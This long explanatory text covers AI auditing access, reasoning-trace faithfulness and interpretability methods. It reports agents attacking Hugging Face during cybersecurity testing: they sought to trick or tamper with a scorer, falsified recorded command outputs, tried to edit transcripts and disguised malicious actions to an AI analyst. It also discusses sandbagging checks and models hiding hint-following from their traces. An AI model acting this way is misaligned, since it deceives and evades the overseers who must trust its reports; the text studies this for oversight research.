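Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe the risks from a company's point of view. An evaluator who can retrain a model and study its safety filters learns how to get past them, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, much as the eight scores reveal the loan formula. Evaluators who work for several companies might carry one company's secrets to another. The weights are the most sensitive, because anyone who copies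 them has the model.

Supervising visitors also takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues add that a company's reputation can suffer if evaluators make worrying behaviour public. That risk may well motivate companies to limit access, but it is a poor reason for the public to accept less.

Casper and colleagues think developers can reduce the risk of leaks to about the level they already accept from their own employees. Employees may even be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Casper and colleagues also doubt that companies will give outsiders more access unless the law requires it. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input-output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

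### Access without handing over the model

One compromise is an interface that runs an auditor's white-box analysis on the company's servers and returns only the result. The auditor could then obtain integrated gradients without holding the weights. Such an interface is hard to design because some results reveal more than they seem to. A small sample of the weights may be harmless, but certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which a company can object to a request and someone rules on the objection. Another proposal is to give auditors a mock model and mock data for developing their tests, which the company then runs on the real model and data.

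Auditors can also work on the company's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts and confidentiality agreements can limit what information the auditors take with them. Financial auditing has long had rules against conflicts of interest.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, consider auditors who belong to the company but report to its board. Such auditors can see more than external ones with less risk of leaks, but outsiders have less reason to consider them independent.

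All these arrangements require the auditor to trust the company about something. If the bank ran a Shapley calculation for her and returned 35, 15 and 10, she would not know whether the bank had used the model that refused the applicant.

### How much access auditors had by 2026

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make the term more concrete:

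- AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information about the model.
- AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, and might suit a release with much greater capabilities.
- AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a release that depends on the evaluation's results.

They also count time as part of access. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With so little time, an evaluator may be unable to design tests for that model or repeat a doubtful result, whatever else the company shows her.

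Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, rank audits on four levels by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

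METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, relied partly on OpenAI when it evaluated the company's GPT-5. METR used AI to review the model's reasoning traces, the intermediate text it writes before an answer. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, although the answers came from the company under evaluation.

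### Investigating after an incident

Auditors usually look for problems in advance. After something has gone wrong, an investigator needs to know why a system produced a particular output, and some of the evidence may already be gone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide an investigation into collecting evidence, preserving it, analysing it and reporting the findings, and show how access changes each task. They reach three different conclusions in their example of the financial assistant that steered clients towards a fraudulent product.

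| Investigator | Access | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that supplied the model | White-box | Someone had poisoned the data used to fine-tune the model | High |
| Financial firm | Grey-box | A suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the firm's policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator | Black-box | The assistant behaved harmfully, but the cause could lie in the model or in its inputs | Low |

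The regulator has to experiment on an imitation of the model, and learns that the supplier has already updated the original. The example is invented. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say nobody has yet evaluated their workflow on a set of real investigations.

Their order for collecting evidence starts with whatever disappears fastest. A model's activations may last less than one request, and the full prompt is usually lost unless somebody logs it. Weights and training data last much longer and often explain the most, but the supplier usually keeps them. The people who first notice a harm therefore tend to have the least access to its cause. The AI Act should help a little, because it requires high-risk systems to record events automatically.

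Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want a verifiable, dated record that ties each output to the exact model version and settings that produced it. Suppose the bank raised its cut-off from 50 to 75 after refusing the applicant. An investigator who resubmitted her application would see it approved with the same score of 70, and might wrongly conclude that the refusal had been a mistake. A record of the old cut-off would prevent this.

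### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, on cybersecurity problems when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated the incident and, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, had outside advisers check its key findings. It also let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, examine how the agents had behaved and why. Their report was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

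According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, the investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, mostly from 7 to 13 July, and could talk to OpenAI's staff. The transcripts included the agents' full reasoning traces, which companies often show customers only as summaries. But the investigators could not run the internal research model responsible for most of the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. They therefore had more evidence than a typical grey-box investigator but could not prompt the model, which even black-box access allows.

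The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relays OpenAI's early account, in which the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. The traces supported a less obvious explanation. Greenblatt reports that the agents had found a general way to cheat within hours, but mistakenly believed that an automatic scorer would reject answers they had clearly obtained by cheating. The reason agents most often gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some were looking for specific solutions or for shared resources. The investigators found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

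The agents wrote down these reasons, but a reasoning trace may not be faithful to what a model computed. The usual check is to change something and run the model again. For instance, the investigators might have told agents that there was no such scorer and counted how many still joined. They couldn't do this with the main model because they couldn't run it again.

The records were not entirely reliable. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified the recorded output of a command. All the cases the investigators saw were easily noticed tests. Agents had also tried to edit past transcripts, but the investigators saw no sign that the agents had altered that week's original copies.

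The three investigators also had far too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which itself accounted for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes the METR researcher Hjalmar Wijk, who called the AI analysis "very credulous" and said that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong pointed to a footnote about one such failure. An agent had described a malicious action in harmless terms, and the AI analyst's account did not make the deception clear. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

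The investigators noticed no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them as saying "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred."

### What the public was told

According to the report's opening statement, reprinted by beSpacific (2026), OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. The investigators also disclosed that they spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, although OpenAI covered the cost of the AI analysis. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded several topics from the investigation's scope, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and earlier incidents during training.

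Some LessWrong readers objected that OpenAI had set the scope, could redact the text, and would decide whether to invite the same people again. One argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. Others pointed out that OpenAI had extended the visit from two days to six when the first data proved inadequate, and that the alternative was only the company's account.

The critics are right about who held the power, and the disclosures don't change that, but they do let a reader judge the findings separately. What the agents wrote is well supported, since outsiders read the traces and reported a motive that differed from OpenAI's early account. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR proposed that investigators ask how motives like these arise from training and deployment. A week of transcripts cannot answer that question or explain why training had produced agents that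 would act on such a motive.

### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with the AI research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation. The list includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training, much more than earlier outside evaluators usually got.

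OpenAI still controls much of the selection. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview and can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Both articles conclude that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, though thezvi welcomes the arrangement and the choice of assessors.

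Apollo's terms, as thezvi quotes them, address some of the problems that critics found in the August investigation. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, including a list of questions they couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish information from an employee only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

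## From 2023: explanations written by language models

The investigators who studied the attack on Hugging Face learned about the agents' motives from text the agents had written. People now rely on language models for explanations in two different situations. A bank can extract scores from its credit model and have a language model turn them into a letter, which anyone with the scores can check. Someone who wants to know why a language model gave a particular answer usually reads its reasoning trace, but has no table of scores to check the trace against.

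### Turning scores into a letter

Researchers use the term "narrative" for a prose explanation written from extracted scores. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites earlier work in which both lay readers and experts preferred narratives to Shapley values and understood the narratives better.

Suppose the bank gives a language model the refused applicant's Shapley values, measured against someone with no problems: 35 for debt, 15 for the missed payment and 10 for short tenure. The model writes:

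> We refused your application mainly because you missed a payment. Your high debt also counted against you, and your short time in your job added slightly to your risk.

The facts about her are right, and each one did raise her score. But the letter gives the missed payment as the main reason, when the table ranks debt first. Few readers would suspect a mistake, because banks are known to care about missed payments.

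He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, tested a procedure for catching such errors:

1. A language model writes a narrative from the table of scores.
2. A language model reads the narrative and records each input's rank, its sign (whether it pushed the prediction up or down) and its value.
3. Ordinary code compares these records with the table and lists any mismatches.
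4. The writer revises the narrative, and the check runs again until it finds no mismatch or reaches a set number of rounds.

| Fact | Rank in letter | Rank in table | Sign in letter | Sign in table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 2 | 1 | Raises risk | Raises risk |
| Missed payment | 1 | 2 | Raises risk | Raises risk |
| Short tenure | 3 | 3 | Raises risk | Raises risk |

For the bank's letter, the code would report rank errors for debt and the missed payment. Swapping two inputs counts as two errors, so rank accuracy is 1/3. Sign and value accuracy are perfect. A value the letter never states counts as correct, so a vague letter can also get a perfect value score.

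He and Martens trained a model on each of five datasets, including German credit records and students' exam results, and took 20 cases from each. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a narrative about the four most important inputs in each case, and repeated this to produce four sets of 100. The researchers kept the worst set so that there would be plenty to correct. About 30 of its narratives contained at least one error.

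When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the checking and rewriting, two revisions reduced the number of unfaithful narratives from 30 to 3 out of 100. Rank accuracy rose from 90.5% to 99.0%, sign accuracy from 95.8% to 100%, and value accuracy from 99.0% to 99.8%. The table shows how many narratives were still unfaithful after two revisions with different models and kinds of feedback.

| Language model | Told which entries were wrong | Also told how to correct them | Also told how to improve the flow |
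|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 28 |

Claude and GPT-5 could usually find the right entry in the original table without instructions, but the other models needed them. The real difference between Claude's 3 and 9 is smaller than it looks, because the checker misread some accurate narratives. The checker had trouble ranking inputs when a narrative called one effect "slight" and another "minor".

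Feedback about flow undid most of the improvement. The agent giving it might suggest grouping similar inputs, which changed their order, or reversing an effect that defied common sense. Language models sometimes reversed such effects unprompted. In one case, the scores showed that a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the model wrote that this had lowered the chance. Editing a narrative to make it smoother and more sensible may therefore make it less faithful.

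The drop from 30 to 3 would probably have been smaller if the researchers had started with typical first drafts. They also didn't search for errors that the checker had missed, because an earlier validation of the method had found none.

The check covers only rank, sign and value. In one narrative that passed, a football team's 22 fouls had hurt a player's chance of an award, "likely reflecting poor discipline". The foul count and its effect came from the table, but nothing in the table supports the remark about discipline. The check can't detect this kind of confabulation.

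The check also does not test whether the scores are true of the model, which He and Martens assume, or the choice of baseline, which determines whether debt or the missed payment comes first.

### Who gets the inaccurate letters

Van den Bulck and colleagues asked whether narratives are worse for some social groups than for others. They took 100 people from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education, all of whom had received an unfavourable prediction. The prediction models did not use protected attributes such as sex, age or race.

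Five language models then wrote narratives about the three most important inputs. They wrote one version with the person's protected attributes in the prompt, one without them, and others with one attribute swapped. If swapping someone's sex changes the narrative, the language model is reacting to sex. If the narratives for men and women still differ when the prompt doesn't mention sex, other facts about them must be causing the difference.

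Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the sign right for 98.6% of inputs and GPT-4.1 for 94.4%, but the two smallest models got it right for only 76.2% (Ministral 14B) and 71.2% (GPT-4o mini). In 86% of the sign errors, the narrative presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call this a "plausible falsehood".

In the credit data, GPT-4o mini tended to rank the applicant's checking account first even when the scores put another input first, apparently reflecting a prior assumption that the account matters most. This is the same kind of mistake as in the loan letter. It affected women more because the checking account was the most important input for only 38% of them, compared with 57% of the men. As a result, the narratives were right about the top input for 90% of men and 65% of women.

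GPT-4o mini made a similar mistake in narratives about employees in Saudi Arabia. Having one to five years of experience counted in their favour, but in 37 of 39 cases the narratives presented it as counting against them, apparently because the language model associates more experience with better outcomes. Women and younger employees more often had this little experience. Hiding a person's sex or age can't fix this, because the error comes from how the language model treats experience.

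Other differences did come from the protected attribute. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained rejections from law school, it stated in 38% of the narratives for non-white applicants, and 12% of those for white applicants, that race and gender had played no part. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the 38% fell to 10%. The statement was true, but it left less room for explanation in narratives limited to 250 words. Non-white applicants' narratives mentioned 14.7% of the less important inputs when the prompt included race, and 28.0% when it did not.

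The study found 19 group differences in accuracy, none of them in narratives by the two most accurate models. Hiding protected attributes removed most of the differences in content and tone. A bank would need both an accurate model and hidden attributes, since an accurate model can still explain less to some applicants. Checking rank, sign and value would catch many plausible falsehoods before the bank sent a letter, but would not cover tone or omissions. The study compared texts and did not test whether the differences made anyone less able to contest a decision.

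### Adding medical knowledge to the scores

In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) describe a system that predicts whether a patient with acute heart failure will die in hospital. To explain a prediction, a language model receives Shapley values along with the patient's measurements, clinical notes, standard medical terms and a set of clinical thresholds. It then writes an account of the patient's risk.

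A different language model rated these narratives against a plain-text version of the Shapley values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Quality | Shapley values as text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Helps the reader make sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

Almost none of the narrative's advantage came from faithfulness. Some of the rest may have come from the notes and medical knowledge, which the plain-text version lacked. No clinicians took part in the rating, although the researchers plan to involve them. The researchers repeated the comparison 30 times but used the same patient's data for every narrative, so the repetitions provide little evidence of how the system would do with other patients.

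To reduce errors, the system used code instead of the language model to write the sections that listed scores and measurements. The language model still added information that was not in its sources. In some runs, a smaller model reported that a patient was receiving two heart drugs, dobutamine and dopamine, when the data showed the patient was receiving neither.

Mixing sources also makes a narrative harder to interpret. The example in the paper mentions acute respiratory failure and suggests that a low oxygen level is probably due to fluid in the lungs. A doctor may find that useful as a summary of the patient, but can't tell from the paragraph whether the prediction model used either fact, so it may be a poor explanation of the prediction. The instructions told the language model not to mention Shapley values or the model's internal workings.

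### Traces that leave out the real reason

Checking a reasoning trace is harder because nobody has a record of the model's reasons. Researchers add something to the prompt that changes the answer, then check whether the trace mentions it. Suppose a bank asks a language model to review an application, and the model approves it. A researcher adds a line saying that the branch manager would refuse, and now the model refuses. If the model normally gives the same answer every time, the added line must have caused the refusal. A trace that discusses only the applicant's debt leaves out the real reason.

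*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 with 13 kinds of reasoning question. In one version, the prompt contained worked examples whose right answer was always "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. When these cues pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the answer the cue pointed to, and only one mentioned the cue.

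The models made up other reasons. In one example, the model had to judge whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen" (the 18-yard box). Without the cue, it correctly said yes. When the cue favoured "implausible", it argued that the phrase was probably from American football or golf.

These models wrote out their steps because the prompt asked them to. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which produce long traces before answering. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 on multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's formatting. When a hint led the model to switch to the suggested answer, Claude's trace acknowledged using the hint 25% of the time and R1's did so 39% of the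 time.

In a further test, the researchers trained models in six settings that rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in five of the settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of their traces, so someone reading those traces for signs of cheating would have missed nearly all of it.

Both experiments show that a trace can omit a decisive influence. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the influences. A model may also need no written reasoning to follow a hint that names an answer, which would make the hint less likely to appear in the trace.

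Later results are mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than similar models without reasoning training, though the study tested only one type of hint. The paper also describes another study, which found that reasoning traces were often unfaithful even without planted hints.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) examined reasoning traces that companies normally hide. Claude Opus 4.8 stated the answer before deriving it in 9 of 18 traces on problems from a mathematics competition. The derivation could be a justification written afterwards or an honest check of an early guess, and the order alone isn't enough to tell which.

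### When the model needs the written steps

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation per token. On a long problem, it can write down an intermediate result and use it later. When it does, the written trace is part of how the model reaches its answer.

Researchers can test this by editing the trace. Suppose a language model is calculating the refused applicant's risk score and has written that debt and the missed payment together add 30 points. An analyst changes the 30 to 0 and lets the model continue. If the model now gives a score of 40 and approves the loan, it was using the written figure. If it still gives 70, it either got the answer some other way or corrected the error.

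Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, studied a small model, Qwen 3-4B, as it judged whether requests for music playlists were safe. They inserted flawed steps halfway through its written reasoning and tracked a signal in its activations that distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones. When the edit changed the model's decision, the signal shifted and stayed shifted over several steps. Otherwise the signal moved only briefly, which suggests that the model largely ignored the edit.

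The sustained shift is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers defined the two groups by whether the edit affected the output. But the experiment shows that the same model can depend on its trace in one case and hardly use it in another, a difference that a single faithfulness figure for the model doesn't capture.

Hints that take work to use test the case for traces better. METR's *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* (2025) repeated the earlier kind of experiment with more complicated hints. When models could not use a hint without writing out the steps, their traces almost always showed that they had used it.

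This is a strong argument for reading traces when the concern is a complicated plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, had to work out how to break in and coordinate with one another. A preference that influences a quick judgement, such as a bias against older applicants, needs no written plan and can much more easily be missing from a trace.

Developers can also try to make models depend more on what they write. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes training methods that reward models when the important steps in a trace influence the answer. One team reported better results on standard mathematics problems. The guide recommends that researchers test whether traces represent the model's decision process before using them as evidence.

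### Spotting errors without knowing the model's reasons

Suppose a trace about a loan lists two missed payments, but the applicant's file shows only one. A loan officer can spot the mistake and review the decision. This is useful even if the model decided on some other basis and wrote the trace afterwards as a justification. Similarly, a teacher can find a faulty step in a written proof without knowing how the student thought of it.

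A faithful trace can also be useless to its reader. It might record thousands of steps that nobody has time to follow, or accurately report a false belief that the reader shares or lacks the expertise to question. *Measuring AI Reasoning* therefore distinguishes a faithful trace from a valid one, in which the reasoning is sound.

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the two properties separately. They call a behaviour "monitorable" if a particular checker can detect it better than a simple baseline can. In one study, they asked a reasoning model to look for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. They then removed from the model's activations a signal associated with identifying a flaw. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random signals.

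That is some evidence that what the trace reported was connected to the answer, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051). A jury of three language models could not judge the analyses reliably, even with the code, the trace and a reference answer. Asked to label each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect, the jury matched the human label 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time. Across three reasoning models, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses.

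One analysis claimed that a hidden character marking the end of a text would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. The jury accepted this claim, but it was wrong because the copying functions stop at the same character. Two human experts given the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was difficult but possible.

In a second study, Li, Ma and colleagues added hints that appealed to an authority. A language model could tell from the traces and answers which answers had changed. But a simple rule that used only the final answers did just as well, so this success wasn't evidence that the traces had helped. Seven analyses of the internals of the model that gave the answers failed to find a compact mechanism behind the change. This doesn't prove that the traces were unfaithful, since the computation may have been spread across the network.

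Anyone who cites one of these results should say which property it supports. A checker that catches mistakes is useful to a company that wants fewer wrong answers, but it does not give an applicant the reason the model rejected her.

### What users see

People who run an open-weight model can read its whole reasoning trace, but the companies behind most closed models show only a summary. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI return summaries through their APIs, typically written by a cheaper, less capable model. On a set of programming problems, Claude's hidden traces were about five times as long as the summaries.

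Companies have several times changed how much of a model's reasoning they show users. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, DeepSeek showed R1's traces in full, which was popular and put pressure on Western companies to be more open. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for the Claude 4 models, quoted in the forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, that only about 5% of traces were long enough to need a summary and that users saw the rest in full. Later documents did not specify whether that was still true.

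When Google replaced Gemini's raw traces with summaries in AI Studio, developers complained in the forum thread *Massive Regression*. Some had used the traces to find mistakes in their prompts. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, users of OpenAI's programming tool Codex complained that the tool displayed only headings. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* explains that applications can receive the raw reasoning in encrypted form, while ChatGPT users see only a summary.

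One reason for hiding traces is that competitors can use them to train their own models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training R1 on output from OpenAI's models. Another reason is that traces can be long and confusing, as the programmer Armin Ronacher notes of open-weight models. He considers this a good reason to separate traces from what users normally see. Poor readability is a reason to offer a summary, but not to withhold the trace from someone who asks for it.

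A summary adds another step at which an explanation can fail. Suppose a trace mentions the decisive reason in 40% of cases, and the summary keeps 80% of those mentions. The reader then learns the reason in 32% of cases. Li, Ma and colleagues warn that a summary can drop a model's expressions of doubt, false starts and corrections, and can make its reasoning look more coherent than it was, but they did not test how often this happens. One developer in the Google thread said that Gemini's summaries were often wrong, but that is a single user's impression.

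Unfaithful summaries would be an easier problem to solve than unfaithful traces, because a summary can be checked against its trace. A company could extract the claims from each summary and compare them with the trace, much as He and Martens compared narratives with Shapley values. Outsiders can't do this while the company keeps the trace private.

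## From 2023: putting a model's internal states into words

A language model's answer and reasoning trace can both leave out the reason for a decision, but the reason may still be present in the model's activations. Anyone with white-box access can record these, but they consist of thousands of numbers for each token at each layer. Since 2023, researchers have developed several ways to turn these numbers into sentences. All of them lose some information, and the most readable ones also add false claims.

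### Sparse autoencoders

Interpreting a network one unit at a time rarely works, apparently because networks represent more concepts than they have units, so each unit takes part in representing many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to separate these concepts. It rebuilds another model's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Each direction is called an internal feature, and researchers take it to stand for a concept. Internal features are different from input features, such as the applicant's income.

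For an activation h, the autoencoder gives each internal feature i a strength fᵢ of zero or more, then adds up the features' directions dᵢ and a constant b:

ĥ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training looks for directions and strengths that minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part penalises the difference between the rebuilt activation ĥ and the original. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero. λ sets the balance between the two. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this objective does not require the features to be readable.

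To see how the penalty works, suppose a language model reads loan applications and its activation has only two numbers. The model represents high debt by adding (1, 0) to the activation, short job tenure by adding (0, 1), and a missed payment by adding (0.6, 0.8).

For an applicant with high debt, a missed payment and a long tenure, the activation is (1.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild it exactly from debt and the missed payment, each at strength 1, or from debt at 1.6 and short tenure at 0.8. The strengths add up to 2 in the first account, which is correct, and 2.4 in the second, so the penalty favours the first.

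The refused applicant has all three problems, and her activation is (1.6, 1.8). The correct strengths are 1 for each problem, which add up to 3. But strengths of 2.25 for a missed payment and 0.25 for debt produce exactly the same activation and add up to only 2.5. The objective therefore gives a better score to an account in which her job tenure is absent and her debt hardly matters. An analyst who checked only the reconstruction would find no error. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so concepts should overlap less and such mix-ups should be rarer, but an accurate reconstruction can't rule them out.

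Much of what an autoencoder rebuilds also has no obvious label. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained one on the language model GPT-2 small as it completed sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Together, the features explained 99.7% of the variation in the activations, but the fifteen that clearly responded to particular names explained only 31%.

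Switching off one of those fifteen features weakened the model's preference for the matching name, but after Munigety switched off all fifteen, the model still chose the right name in 98% of the test sentences. The features that responded most exclusively to one name tended to affect the output less. This was one simple task on an old model, but it suggests that the clearest feature may not be the most important.

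By mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several known faults in the method. Some features never become active, some duplicate others, and a single concept may split into several features. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce a different set of features.

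### Labels written by a language model

To name a feature, someone has to look at the passages on which it is most active and work out what they have in common. A large model can have millions of features, so researchers delegate this to other language models. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the procedure in 2023 for individual neurons (single units) in GPT-2, and others later applied it to sparse autoencoders:

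1. Collect passages on which the feature is strongly active.
2. Have a language model write a short label for what they share.
3. Give another language model the label and some text, and have it predict how active the feature is on each token.
4. Score the label by how closely the predictions match the real activations.

The score measures how well a label predicts a feature's activity, so a label can score well without describing what the feature responds to. Suppose a feature responds to high debt, and every applicant in the sample with high debt also has a low income. The label "low income" could get a perfect score on that sample, but it would make the wrong prediction for a well-paid applicant with high debt. According to Šekrst and Geld, Bills and colleagues acknowledged that their score can't distinguish a label that describes what a neuron does from one that describes something correlated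 with it.

The procedure also loses information at the start, so a label based on the strongest examples may not fit the many passages that activate the feature only slightly.

### Tracing an answer through a replacement model

A label describes when a feature is active, but not how the model uses it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* explains that this use is difficult to trace because a sparse autoencoder's features typically combine very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response.

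In 2025, researchers at Anthropic built a replacement model containing a "cross-layer transcoder", a network trained to imitate the original model's computation using features that researchers can inspect. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph showing how much each feature contributed to other features and to the answer. They prune the weaker contributions and group related features by hand to make the graph small enough to read, so it leaves out part of the computation and depends partly on their judgement.

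Šekrst and Geld describe one of these graphs. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas feature in the original model with a California feature, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the graph had been wrong about Texas, the swap would probably have had some other effect.

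Without an experiment like this, a graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the replacement model. Researchers judge the replacement by how well its outputs match the original's, but two models can produce the same outputs in different ways, as the bank's model and the two-condition rule did. The swap reduces this worry because the original model produces the answer, although the features still belong to the replacement. Each graph also takes people a lot of work, so nobody can make one for every answer a popular chatbot gives.

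### Asking questions about an activation

A specialist still has to write the explanation when using features and graphs. A verbaliser, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, produces the text itself. One kind, the activation oracle, answers questions about those activations. For example, an auditor could record a language model's activations while the model reviews a loan application, put them into the oracle, and ask whether they contain information about the applicant's race.

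Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert each activation at a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ × vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Here vᵢ is the activation under study and hᵢ is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder. The formula scales vᵢ to the length of hᵢ and adds the result to hᵢ. The oracle receives the direction of vᵢ but loses any information carried by its original length.

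The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about the instructions a model was following, such as an instruction to act like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some required the oracle to give the words just before or after the recorded tokens. Training took fairly little computing, at 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion weights.

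Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles can reveal something that isn't in the text, using models that other researchers had trained to play the game Taboo. Each model gives hints about a secret word that appears in neither the hints nor the prompt, so apart from lucky guesses, an oracle can find it only through the activations. The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another test, where the models followed hidden coded instructions, the oracle did better, 59% to 52%. On two of the three tests of secret-keeping, oracles did at least as well as the best black-box method.

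### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

An auditor has to know what to ask an oracle, and the question may suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. Their main method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), needs neither questions nor examples of correct descriptions. It uses two copies of the model under study:

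1. The verbaliser receives an activation where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description of a few short passages.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an activation from it.
3. Training software compares this activation with the original and adjusts both copies to bring them closer.

If V is the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, training minimises the average of

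‖h − R(V(h))‖²

This resembles the sparse autoencoder's objective, but an English text replaces the list of features. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation did not survive the trip through English. Each NLA also describes one token at one layer, and ignores the activation's length.

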